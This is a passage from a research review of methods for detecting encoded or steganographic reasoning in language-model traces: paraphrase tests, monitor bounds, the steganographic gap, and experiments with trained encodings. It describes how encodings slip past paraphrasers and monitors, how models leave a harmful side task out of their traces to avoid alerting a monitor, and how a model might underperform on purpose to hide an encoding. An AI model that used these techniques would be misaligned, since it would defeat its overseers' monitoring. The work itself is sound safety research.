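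Let r be a reworded version of the trace z, and let f be filler of the same length. The gain from real text over filler then splits into two parts:

log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x,f) = [log p(a|x,r) − log p(a|x,f)] + [log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x,r)]

In the earlier example, the answer had a probability of 0.35 after filler and 0.99 after the trace, a gain of 1.50 bits. If its probability after the paraphrase is 0.93, then 1.41 of those bits survive rewording and 0.09 depend on the original words. If it is 0.40, then 0.19 bits survive and 1.31 depend on the original words. But the amount attributed to the original words includes anything the paraphrase damaged, such as ordinary reasoning that it garbled or left out.

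### The 2023 test

Lanham and colleagues suggested two ways that training from human feedback might lead a model to encode its reasoning. The training may reward correct answers while favouring short ones, which would encourage the model to pack more into each word. It may also discourage some kinds of reasoning and so encourage the model to disguise them.

To test for this, Lanham's group had a language model paraphrase the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. They didn't show the paraphraser the question, so it was less likely to add reasoning that would help answer it. The tested model then wrote the rest of the trace and chose an answer. They did not reword the whole trace at once, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model would have just repeated it.

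Lanham and colleagues paraphrased increasing amounts of the trace and compared accuracy with and without the paraphrasing. Accuracy stayed close to the original for almost all tasks and paraphrase lengths, and they concluded that the wording was unlikely to be responsible for the gain. If it were, accuracy should have fallen as more of the trace was reworded. On AQuA, where the trace helped most, it would have fallen towards the 28% that the model scored without a trace.

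This conclusion depends mainly on AQuA. On the other seven tasks, the trace changed accuracy by less than five points, so a paraphrase had little benefit to remove. A paraphrase could also change many answers without changing accuracy, as the traces did on LogiQA. Because the tested model finished each trace in its own words, it could have resumed an encoding after the reworded part.

### Training on reworded traces

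Modern traces are far longer. An experimenter could adapt the test to them by stopping the model after each paragraph, replacing that paragraph with a paraphrase and letting the model continue. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tried this in an exploratory experiment and found that it seemed to distract the model. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%. A fall in accuracy under this test would therefore be weak evidence of encoding.

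Roger's main test uses the paraphrases as training data instead:

1. Collect traces from a trained reasoning model. Roger took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model paraphrase them. Roger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with random sampling to vary the wording and instructions to standardise the format.
3. Train one copy of the reasoning model's base model to imitate the original traces, and another copy to imitate the paraphrases.
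4. Give both copies new problems and compare their accuracy. Each copy writes its own trace from beginning to end, with no paraphraser involved.

If the original traces relied on an encoding that the paraphrases removed, the second copy should do worse. On 1,500 MATH attempts, the two copies' accuracy differed by about 1.4 percentage points, whereas the gap between reasoning and answering without a trace was more than 50. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. They were much less accurate overall, but the choice between original and paraphrased traces again made little difference.

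Two further copies learned to answer after an empty trace or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both performed poorly, so the benefit came from the text and not just from the extra token positions. Roger also deleted words at random from the training traces of one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more, whether the traces were originals or paraphrases. He considers this result ambiguous, because a base model may struggle to imitate badly damaged text even if the text contains no encoding.

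In the discussion under the post, Roger turns the small gap into a rough limit on encoding. Let E be the accuracy that encoding contributes, d the share of the encoding that paraphrasing destroys, and g the gap between the two copies. If paraphrasing has no other effect,

g = dE, so E = g/d

From reading the paraphrases, he thinks they must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. With d = 0.2 and g = 1.4, encoding contributes at most 7 points. He would worry about a gap of 5 points on a future model, because encoding could then contribute 25 points. He cautions that accuracy may not add up in this way. Very little readable reasoning might produce most of the benefit, leaving the model free to use the rest of its trace for something else.

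A commenter objected that maths training gives a model little reason to encode anything unless the training penalises long traces. Roger replied that this model's trace length was adjustable, although the experiment used only fairly generous limits. He thinks the result mostly rules out the idea that English is so inefficient compared with a code that even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning. Traces written under tight limits would be a harder test.

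### The test in system cards

Anthropic has since used the method on newer models and published the results in the system cards that accompany its releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test with 11,000 maths traces from the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the paraphrases with a new prompt, because Roger's paraphraser more often repeated large chunks of the original. The copies trained on original and paraphrased traces performed very similarly on AIME 2025. However, that competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of a few points would be hard to detect even with 16 attempts at each.

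Anthropic concludes that any information the paraphrases lost did not contribute meaningfully to performance, and that people can therefore probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths traces. The second conclusion is less certain because some encodings survive paraphrase. The traces came from a version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects that encoding would emerge gradually, if at all, and that the final model would give a similar result.

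Anthropic repeated the test in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 traces and an internal maths benchmark, and again found very similar performance. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, gives the chart's values as about 86.5% for both copies and 16.3% for an empty trace. On those figures, rewording removed almost none of the trace's benefit of about 70 points.

Paraphrasing can only test for information that is in the text. Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview may not always write down what a monitor would need, even though it probably doesn't encode information in its reasoning. In an evaluation where models had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Claude Opus 4.5 referred to that task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, only 26%. A model that leaves the side task out of its trace would pass a paraphrase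 test, since the trace contains nothing about the task to reword.

The tables of contents of two later system cards list no paraphrase test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has a section on monitoring that includes how well the model can control what it writes in its trace. The card also describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also tests this control and ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested. Neither finding is evidence of a code, since specialists also write dense prose full of jargon, but both are reasons to rerun the paraphrase test rather than rely on results from older models.

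### How the comparison can go wrong

A paraphrase can lower accuracy even when there is no encoding. It may omit a step, introduce a mistake, or use a style that is rare in the base model's training text and therefore harder to imitate. To reduce this last risk, Roger asked for ordinary English and standard mathematical notation. He also removed traces whose paraphrases were more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, about a tenth of the total. Accuracy was slightly worse in a variant that paraphrased traces in separate chunks, but he hadn't applied the length filter there, so missing content may explain part of the loss.

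The printed examples suggest that his paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. In one original trace, the model correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and writes that it will double-check. One paraphrase replaces the plan to double-check with "This is wrong." A model trained on paraphrases picked up this phrase and used it right after correctly stating that it needed the cosecant of 30°. Overall accuracy barely fell, so similar accuracy isn't good evidence that paraphrases have kept the meaning.

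The test can also miss an encoding, because the paraphrases may be easier to learn from than the originals, which would make up for whatever was lost in rewording. *Shape of Thought* found that models trained on human-written traces performed better when a language model had paraphrased the traces first. The paper attributes this to the paraphrased text being closer to the model's own way of writing.

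Both kinds of error fit into Roger's sum. Let h be the accuracy that paraphrasing costs for reasons unrelated to encoding, with a negative value if the paraphrases are easier to learn from. Then

g = dE + h, so E = (g − h)/d

Suppose paraphrasing adds 5 points by making the traces easier to learn from, so h = −5. With the same gap of 1.4 points and d = 0.2, encoding could contribute 32 points instead of 7. If lost meaning and unfamiliar style explain the whole gap, then h = 1.4 and encoding contributes nothing. Nobody has measured h in these experiments, so a small gap limits the role of encoding only if these other effects of paraphrasing are also small.

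The base model might also fail to learn an encoding that the original traces do contain. A reasoning model could develop one over long reinforcement learning, and 10,000 examples might be too few to teach it to another model. Both copies would then reason without it and score about the same. But the copy trained on the original traces should then do clearly worse than the model that wrote them. Roger found only a small difference, which makes this explanation unlikely for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's accounts of the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tests don't include this comparison.

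The model that wrote the traces might have used an encoding even if perfect paraphrases yield equal accuracy. Roger points out that an encoding might help a model during reinforcement learning by leading it to better reasoning that it can also express in plain words. A base model could then learn that reasoning from the paraphrases and do well without the encoding. Equal accuracy therefore suggests only that a model can reach this level without an encoding.

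### When a paraphrase does more damage than a mistake

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example of how disruptive paraphrasing can be. The study tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, to find out whether models depend more on their traces in languages with less training text.

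On knowledge questions, changing one word of the trace to its opposite shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. Resck and colleagues suggest that models rely on the trace more often when they can't recall the answer. Average dependence on the trace showed no such trend across languages on questions that mostly required mathematics. The Yoruba figure calls for some caution because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of questions in that language, compared with 97% in English.

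They also paraphrased the traces with Qwen2.5-14B. They told the model to use different words and sentence structures but made preserving the exact meaning an "absolute priority". The paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as the deliberate mistakes did.

| | One-word mistake | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the trace edited | One word | The first three quarters |
| Rest of the trace | Left as it was | Written again by the tested model |
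| Median similarity to the original, by language | At least 0.99 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Answers changed | 8% | 16% |

Resck's group therefore treat paraphrasing as a way of corrupting the trace, not as a test for encoding, partly because the paraphrases changed so much of the text. But their similarity score is based on how many characters would have to change, so even a paraphrase that preserved the meaning perfectly would score low. The score shows that the wording changed, as intended, but not whether the meaning did.

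Their other reason comes from comparing languages. On knowledge questions, adding mistakes to the trace and paraphrasing it both changed the answer more often in languages with less training text. By Lanham and colleagues' interpretation of these tests, the results with mistakes suggest that the models are more faithful in those languages, while the results with paraphrases suggest that they are less faithful. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a model that depends more on its trace is more exposed to any change in it, and this explanation doesn't require an encoding.

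The 16% and 8% also come from different procedures. A one-word mistake leaves the end of the trace intact, including any sentence that names the answer. After a paraphrase, the tested model has to write a new ending and may reach a different conclusion. The models always chose the most probable next token, so they would have written the same ending every time from an unedited opening. The comparison therefore can't show how many answers would have changed just because a harmless rewording led the model to a different ending. In addition, only 49–67% of the mistakes, depending on the language, replaced a single word as instructed.

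Telling a model to preserve the meaning doesn't guarantee that it will, and an answer can change after a paraphrase for several ordinary reasons. None of this makes the 16% evidence of encoding.

### What a paraphrase experiment should report

The most important addition is a direct check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. People, or a judge model whose labels people have checked, should compare a sample of paraphrases with the originals step by step and count lost calculations, altered numbers and changes in how certain a statement is. These changes can be small. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the original trace ends with the conclusion that being waves is "the only similarity" between light and sound, but in the paraphrase they are similar in being waves and differ in many ways. Losing the word "only" could change the answer to a multiple-choice question. A separate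 check is to test whether another model can solve the problems equally well from both versions. This is related to the steganographic gap, which is the difference between what the model that wrote a trace gains from it and what an outside reader gains.

A report should also state how much of the wording changed, because a paraphraser that copies most of the text will pass the meaning check but test almost nothing. Using several paraphrasers, including some from other developers, would show whether the result depends on how one model rewords text. If a model continues from a paraphrased opening, the experimenter should also sample several continuations from the original opening to measure how often the answer changes without any edit.

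For the training version, the report should give at least three other accuracies alongside the two: those of the model that wrote the traces, a copy trained with no trace and a copy trained on filler. The first tests whether the base model learned to reason as the original did, and the others show how much an encoding could have helped. All the scores should have margins of error, because "very similar" can mean a gap of 1 point or 5, and Roger's calculation multiplies that gap by five.

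The best way to test the method is to apply it to a model trained to encode its reasoning. If paraphrasing doesn't lower that model's accuracy, a similar result for an ordinary model is little evidence that its reasoning isn't encoded. Liu and colleagues' paraphrasability score, which measures how rewording affects individual traces, needs the same kind of validation.

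## Whether an outside reader gets as much from the trace

A trace could make an answer much more probable through content that no human reader can see. Paraphrasing the trace tests for some kinds of hidden content, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any message carried by the text's meaning. Another test is to give the unaltered trace to a second model. If that model gains as much from the trace as the model that wrote it, outside readers can probably use the useful content.

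A high contribution has at least four possible sources, and they differ in what an outside reader could learn:

| Source of the contribution | Can an outside reader predict the answer? | Can the reader tell what led to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | No | No |
| The answer, stated early without grounds | Yes | No |
| An influence the trace never names | Usually | No |

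Contribution scores all measure how the model that wrote the trace responds to it, so they can't show whether an outside reader gets as much from it. In one set of training runs by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, the run with the highest mutual information produced traces that the monitor could no longer read, although that model also became much worse at its task.

### How much a monitor can gain

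A monitor usually looks for one property of the answer, W, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible guess about W from the prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible guess from the prompt alone. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(W;Z|X))

Information here is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. If I(W;Z|X) is zero, δ is also zero.

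The upper limit is loose. Suppose W is a yes-or-no property, both values are equally likely given the prompt, and the trace carries 0.119 bits about it. The formula allows a gain of 41 percentage points, from 50% to 91%. But a second result in the same paper, based on Fano's inequality, limits accuracy to at most 70%. Reaching 90% takes at least 0.531 bits and reaching 99% takes at least 0.919, so going from 90% to 99% takes about three times as much additional information as going from 50% to 70%.

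Much of the slack comes from a proof step that adds up the differences between two probability distributions across all options. Half of that sum is enough, because any probability one option gains, the others must lose. The limit then becomes √(I(W;Z|X)/2), which is 20 points in this example, close to Fano's result.

The information that a trace carries about the answer divides into two parts:

I(A;Z|X) = I(W;Z|X) + I(A;Z|W,X)

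The first part covers the property the monitor checks for, and the second covers everything else in the answer. The equation holds because W depends only on the prompt and the answer, so once those are known, the trace adds no information about W.

Suppose a model writes one of four programs with equal probability. Each uses one of two sorting methods and either solves the task properly or cheats.

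| What the trace reveals | Information about the program | Part about cheating | Part about the rest | Best accuracy on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| The sorting method | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Whether the program cheats | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The two traces in the middle rows have the same mutual information with the program, but only one of them helps a monitor detect cheating. Information about the answer is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. If the total is zero, the trace contains no information about cheating, but a positive total may all come from the second part, which doesn't help the monitor detect it.

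A trace can carry information about W without improving a monitor's accuracy. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time, and a certain phrase appears in a tenth of its traces. With the phrase, it cheats 30% of the time, and without it, about 2%. The monitor's best guess is "no cheating" either way, so its accuracy stays at 95% and δ is zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a monitor when the behaviour is rare, since the phrase is still useful: checking that tenth of the traces by hand would find three fifths of the cheating.

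### Two ways a monitor can fail

These limits apply to an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the writing model would respond to every trace. It could read the comma code from the Huhulian example, because the writing model can. A real monitor has to predict the answer from the trace and then judge whether the predicted answer has property W.

Let q be the monitor's prediction of the answer, g the correct judgement of an answer and v the monitor's judgement. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that the monitor's error ε satisfies

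ε ≤ E[KL(P(A|X,Z) ‖ q(A|X,Z))] + E[KL(g(W|X,A) ‖ v(W|X,A))]

and that its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε). E stands for an average over prompts, traces and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the information gap, which is large when the monitor can't interpret the trace as the writing model does. The second is the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the answer even if it could see it.

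A monitor has an information gap if it mistakes the comma code for ordinary prose. If it understands a plan to return the expected test values but doesn't recognise this as cheating, it has an elicitation error. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. They cite monitors that failed because a trace contained a misleading justification or an instruction aimed at the monitor.

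A large information gap isn't always harmful. A monitor might be unable to predict a program's variable names and still detect cheating every time. The names would add to the first term, but the sum is only an upper limit on the error.

Using the model that wrote the trace as the monitor reduces the first term to zero, provided that it predicts the answer exactly as it would when continuing the trace. It may not do so if a prompt asks it to judge the text instead. Overseers also have reason not to rely on a model's verdict about its own hidden reasoning, since it might hide that reasoning as the monitor too.

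### The steganographic gap

The older theory of steganography compares a suspect text with a known distribution of text without hidden messages. Nobody has such a distribution for reasoning traces, and collecting one would require knowing which traces have none. Asking a judge model whether a trace looks strange is also unreliable, because odd wording can be a harmless product of training and a good code can look like normal prose.

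*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what two readers can do with the trace. It builds on usable information but measures the benefit in units that suit the task, such as accuracy, because log-probabilities from different models are hard to compare.

Let B_w be the rise in the writing model's accuracy when it has the trace, and B_r the rise in an outside reader's. The steganographic gap is

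Δ = B_w − B_r

Dividing the gap, B_w − B_r, by B_w gives the normalised gap, 1 − B_r/B_w. If B_w is positive and the outside reader gets some of the same benefit, this is the share of the benefit that the reader misses. If the trace doesn't help the writing model, the normalised gap is undefined, so the test suits only tasks where it does.

In the invented example below, the writing model's accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, a benefit of 50 points.

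| Outside reader | Without trace | With trace | Benefit | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability, understands part of the trace | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 30 points | 0.6 |
| Equal ability, understands all of it | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 0 points | 0 |
| Weaker, understands all of it | 20% | 80% | 60 points | −10 points | −0.2 |
| Stronger, understands all of it | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 40 points | 0.8 |

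The strong reader in the last row understands the whole trace, yet it produces a larger gap than the reader who understands only part of it. The strong reader could already answer most of the questions without the trace, so reading it could improve its accuracy only slightly. A fair comparison therefore needs readers with similar accuracy both without the trace and when reading ordinary text.

In most of their experiments, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues sampled several traces per question. They gave both readers the same prompts, with and without the trace, and told them to answer immediately so that neither could replace the trace with its own reasoning. The readers' task can differ from the one the trace was written for. The researchers might ask both readers to predict the answer, or to determine whether the trace refers to being tested.

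### Tests with known encodings

Because current models show only early signs of encoding, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues created a difference between the readers artificially. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote traces for maths, exam and coin-flip questions. It then answered from its original traces, while the outside reader received copies with some of the words disguised. When the outside reader was a second copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from zero with no words disguised to one with all of them disguised.

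With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, the gap was negative when few words were disguised. The small model was worse at answering directly, so it gained more from a readable trace than the writing model did. The gap can therefore be negative even when the trace contains some encoding, because the extra help a weak reader gets from the readable part may outweigh what it loses by missing the encoded part.

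These experiments confirm that the score works as intended, but the two readers read different texts. A more realistic test used three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained to track a series of coin flips. One reasoned in ordinary words, and the other two learned private vocabularies of different sizes.

| Writing model | Outside reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | Same model | 0.01 |
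| Small vocabulary | Model using ordinary words | 0.70 |
| Large vocabulary | Same model | About 0 |
| Large vocabulary | Model that knew half the vocabulary | 0.29 |
| Large vocabulary | Model using ordinary words | 0.92 |

In the last row, the trace raised the writing model's accuracy by 52 points and the outside reader's by only about four. The reader that knew half the vocabulary gained 37 points, and its gap was 0.29. The reader of the small vocabulary was missing the same number of terms, two, but its gap was 0.70. Counting unfamiliar terms is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a reader can do. The reader with half the vocabulary could probably work out much of the rest from context.

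Giving outside readers more time to think about the trace also reduced the gap, and they more often worked out what the private terms meant. So how encoded a trace appears depends partly on the reader's effort. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the writing model's answers. It nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the traces more useful to the outside reader.

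### Signals in plain sight

A model can use a systematic scheme to pass on information without hiding that information from other models. To test this, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise loan applications and then decide on each one from its summary. In the data, the bank rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one, while a rule based on income and expenses would have been right only 70% of the time. The training encouraged a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and discouraged any mention of nationality. The trained model's decisions were about 90% accurate.

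The outside reader was the original, untrained model. Both readers saw the application with the nationality removed, and then the same application with the summary.

| Task | Trained model's accuracy with summary | Original model's accuracy with summary | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the loan decision | 88% | 88% | −1.00 |
| Name the nationality | 44% | 46% | 0.00 |

Neither task produced a positive gap. For the loan decision, the two models' matching accuracies show that they used the tone equally well. The −1.00 gap comes entirely from their different accuracies without the summary. The summary added 11 points to the trained model's accuracy and, by the definition of the gap, must have added about 22 to the original model's, so the trained model was already better at predicting the decision from the application alone.

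The summary didn't help either model identify nationality. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues infer that the summaries don't encode nationality in a form either model can decode. But nationality determined the decision in this dataset, so anyone who knew that rule and could predict the decision 88% of the time could have named the nationality equally often. The tone carried the information, but neither model could use it here, not even the one that had learned to vary its tone by nationality. This is a reason to doubt that a model can always interpret its own traces when asked.

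A scheme that outside readers can follow may also become one they can't. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues report that in the earlier study on which this experiment was based, the model first conveyed nationality through sentiment. After much more training, it switched to a scheme that the original model couldn't follow.

### When the readers don't match

A positive gap shows that the outside reader missed something, but this may be because the readers differ in ability, not because the writing model hid anything. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues show this with a signal that is a yes-or-no value with random noise added and has no hidden content. A reader that can set a sensible threshold gets the value right 69% of the time, while one that always says yes is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

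They suggest repeating the test with readers of varying ability and treating a gap that persists with capable readers as stronger evidence of encoding. This helps when the original reader was too weak, but it can mislead when a stronger reader already knows many of the answers, because the trace then improves that reader's accuracy less and the gap grows. Reporting each reader's accuracy with and without the trace, as well as the gap, would reveal this problem.

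Unfamiliar formatting can have the same effect. In another loan experiment, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries that signalled nationality in six ways, some through formatting, some through wording and some through the facts presented or their interpretation. They trained an outside reader on ordinary summaries. The first model always got the decision right, while the outside reader was right for 48–74% of the summaries, depending on the type of signal.

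The largest gap, 52 points, involved a formatting signal. The outside reader accepted almost every applicant because the summaries were very different from those it was trained on. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, so about a third of the apparent gap came from unfamiliar text.

Paraphrasing barely changed the gap for the two signals in the summary's content. An aggressive paraphraser reduced one gap from 48 to 42 points and left the other at about 30, so the paraphrase-and-distil test would have missed these signals. But the outside-reader test's advantage also depended on the researchers knowing what information to look for, since they chose a task in which the hidden information determined the right answer.

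### The choice of task

The same trace can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues took traces for maths and exam questions, inserted remarks about being evaluated into some of them, and then disguised the words but left the numbers readable. The gap in predicting the answer stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough. But the gap in detecting the remarks rose sharply as more words were disguised, and an auditor who tested only answer prediction would have missed it.

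Running more tests reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, a trace could carry a hidden message that is irrelevant to all of them but that another task would reveal. This matters less when overseers know what they are worried about, since a message that helps a model cheat on code should affect a test about cheating on code.

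An audit may also miss a hidden message because it lacks context. In a second proof, the message is useless by itself but useful when combined with a fact that the auditor left out of the test. For example, its meaning might depend on whether the model is being tested or deployed. The gap would then be zero in the audit and positive in use. A message whose effects come long after the test would go undetected in the same way.

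The definition also compares each reader's best possible performance, while experiments measure performance with particular prompts. The measured gap will be too large if the outside reader underperforms, and too small if the writing model does, perhaps deliberately. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that a model trying to conceal an encoding would have to match its performance to the outside reader's, which would be difficult if it didn't know which reader the auditor was using.

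### Influences the trace never names

An outside reader may be able to predict an answer from a trace without learning what produced it. Linzmayer and Elhadad studied this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (September 2026) by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In the other, it only asserted that the wrong option was correct.

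The bare assertion led all three models to choose the suggested option more often than the fabricated claim did. The rates were 73% and 63% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, and 49% and 21% for GPT-5.4. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in at least 81% of their traces. The final responses of all three models often left it out.

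To find out how the sentence worked when the trace didn't mention it, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 such traces from the 14-billion-parameter model, 20 for each kind of misleading sentence. All of them ended in the suggested wrong answer. They then followed four steps:

1. Cut the trace at regular points, four sentences apart.
2. Put the text up to each cut after the same question, with the misleading sentence removed.
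3. Have the model continue and answer, 30 times for each cut.
4. Record how often it gives the suggested wrong answer.

The misleading sentence is no longer in the prompt, so it can affect the new answers only through the transplanted text. This is a finer-grained version of Zaman and Srivastava's indirect-effect test, which transplanted whole traces.

| Kind of misleading sentence | Point at which the wrong answer reached 50% | Average probability of the wrong answer over the trace |
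|---|---|---|
| Fabricated clinical claim | 35% of the way through | 0.56 |
| Bare assertion | 72% of the way through | 0.24 |

Both columns give medians across traces. The fabricated claim seems to have shaped the reasoning long before most traces would state a conclusion. For the bare assertion, the first half of the text usually wasn't enough by itself to lead the model to the wrong answer. The assertion may have influenced the answer mainly through the prompt until the model neared its conclusion, and then through text that favoured or named the wrong option.

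The experiment can't establish how much of either rise the misleading sentence caused. Linzmayer and Elhadad chose traces that had ended in the wrong answer, and such traces would tend to lead back to that answer even if the model had made the error unaided. They required the sentence to raise the wrong answer's frequency by more than 20 percentage points on each question, so it probably had some influence, but they had no matching traces that reached the same wrong answer without the sentence. As they point out, the later rise after a bare assertion could just reflect when models ordinarily settle on an answer.

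Selective emphasis could also explain the result, without any hidden code. A trace could describe at length the symptoms that fit the suggested diagnosis and mention the others only briefly, in sentences any doctor could follow. Linzmayer and Elhadad used the same model to write the traces and to continue the transplanted text, so they can't distinguish this slant from encoded content. Giving the same openings to another model would help separate the two. If its answers shifted just as strongly toward the wrong diagnosis, the slant would be readable by more than the model that wrote it.

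The steganographic gap for predicting the answer would then be near zero, although the reader still wouldn't know about the misleading sentence. The bound on a monitor's gain doesn't cover this case well either, because W is a property of the answer and the overseer wants to know what caused the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not apply when the aim is to monitor the process that produced an answer.

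Reading the trace did help a monitor detect that something had steered the model. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave GPT-4.1 mini either a trace or a final response and asked how likely it was that something other than clinical evidence had influenced the decision. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the unaffected cases, the monitor caught 46% of the misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, or 78% when its instructions described the typical signs. It never caught more than 32% from final responses. The researchers wrote the descriptions after studying the same data, so 78% is probably higher than they would get on new cases. Traces and responses that didn't mention the misleading sentence were consistently harder to classify than those that did.

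### How well models can reason in hidden form

How likely encoded reasoning is to explain a high contribution depends on how well models can do it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, September 2026) distinguishes three abilities that earlier discussions often treated as one. The first is hiding a given value inside ordinary text. The second is working through a problem in text that is plainly unreadable. The third is working through a problem in text that looks like an innocent answer to a different question. Only the third would let a model use its trace for hidden calculation without a reader noticing anything odd.

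Models readily learned the first two skills, whether from examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning or training on worked examples. On most tasks, they learned to reason inside innocent-looking text only from training on worked examples, the strongest form of help. Even then, they succeeded in just six of eleven combinations of model and task, and those successes took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hiding a given value. Two of the five failures are less informative than the others because Schulz and colleagues stopped those runs after only twice the training that the simpler skill had needed.

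When models failed, they typically got the first few steps right, and then their accuracy fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those early steps in their activations and only recorded the results in the text. To go further, a model would have to read back its last hidden result, calculate the next one and hide that too, while writing a sensible answer to the other question. The researchers suggest that this is too much for one pass through the network, though they didn't test that explanation.

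One important exception was an innocent-looking task whose answer required many arbitrary choices, which a model could use to hide information without changing the answer's meaning. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 reached 92% accuracy on the hidden problem while doing this task, compared with 46% when it answered the problem directly and 50% for guessing. None of the other eight models succeeded without training, but a midsized open model learned to do it through reinforcement learning. A larger open model learned even when the training rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem.

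To test whether successful models used their hidden text, Schulz and colleagues altered one of the hidden values partway through. Many models carried the error into later steps, as they would if they were calculating from the text. Two others produced values that matched neither the original nor the altered sequence. After the first three or four steps, none of the models recovered the original sequence. The researchers call this good evidence that the models relied on the text, but not conclusive, because an altered value also puts a model in an unusual situation.

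When a trace in ordinary prose contributes heavily to the answer to a hard problem, these results make encoded reasoning an unlikely explanation, at least for models like those tested. The results apply less well to tasks with many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues note that transcripts of AI agents at work contain many such choices, and recommend that monitors pay closer attention to the passages where they occur.

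The study estimates what models can learn, and it gave them more help than ordinary training would. Its hidden problems were also much simpler than planning a deception. But the researchers had models hide the reasoning in their answers, with the trace switched off, and they could test the most capable models only by prompting, so they trained smaller ones. In both the prompting and the reinforcement-learning experiments, the more capable model succeeded where others had failed, so hiding reasoning may not stay difficult.

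## Training experiments that check what the scores track

To find out whether a score works, researchers need cases where they already know what it should show, and ordinary models don't provide any. If truncation suggests that a model settled its answer early, researchers have no separate record of when it did. Agreement between two scores doesn't help much, since both could be wrong for the same reason. Researchers can instead train a model to have a known fault and see whether the scores detect it, or reward a model for a high score and see what else changes.

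### Three faults built in on purpose

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, to exhibit post-hoc, encoded or unwritten reasoning. They used three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating with dates, and finding the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15–18% of these problems without a trace and at least 92.5% with one, so an ordinary trace should contribute a lot on these tasks.

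Each fault had its own training set of 5,000 examples per task. For post-hoc reasoning, the prompt stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. For encoded reasoning, a fixed codebook replaced the important words in each trace. In the grid task, for example, 0 became "plankton", 1 became "minnow" and an island became a "reef". For unwritten reasoning, each trace was about a different task from the question, so a question about a binary string might be followed by date calculations and then the right answer.

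They then tested three scores. Let L be the negative log-probability of the model's answer after its own trace, which is low when the model is confident. The other quantities are the same thing after a change to the trace:

necessity = (L_direct − L) / (L_direct + L)

substantivity = (L_irrelevant − L) / (L_irrelevant + L)

paraphrasability = (L − L_reworded) / (L + L_reworded)

For L_direct, the prompt tells the model not to reason. For L_irrelevant, reasoning from an unrelated task replaces the trace, token for token. For L_reworded, GPT-4o-mini paraphrases the trace. All three scores lie between −1 and 1, and Liu's group expected each fault to leave its own pattern:

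| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Unwritten | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
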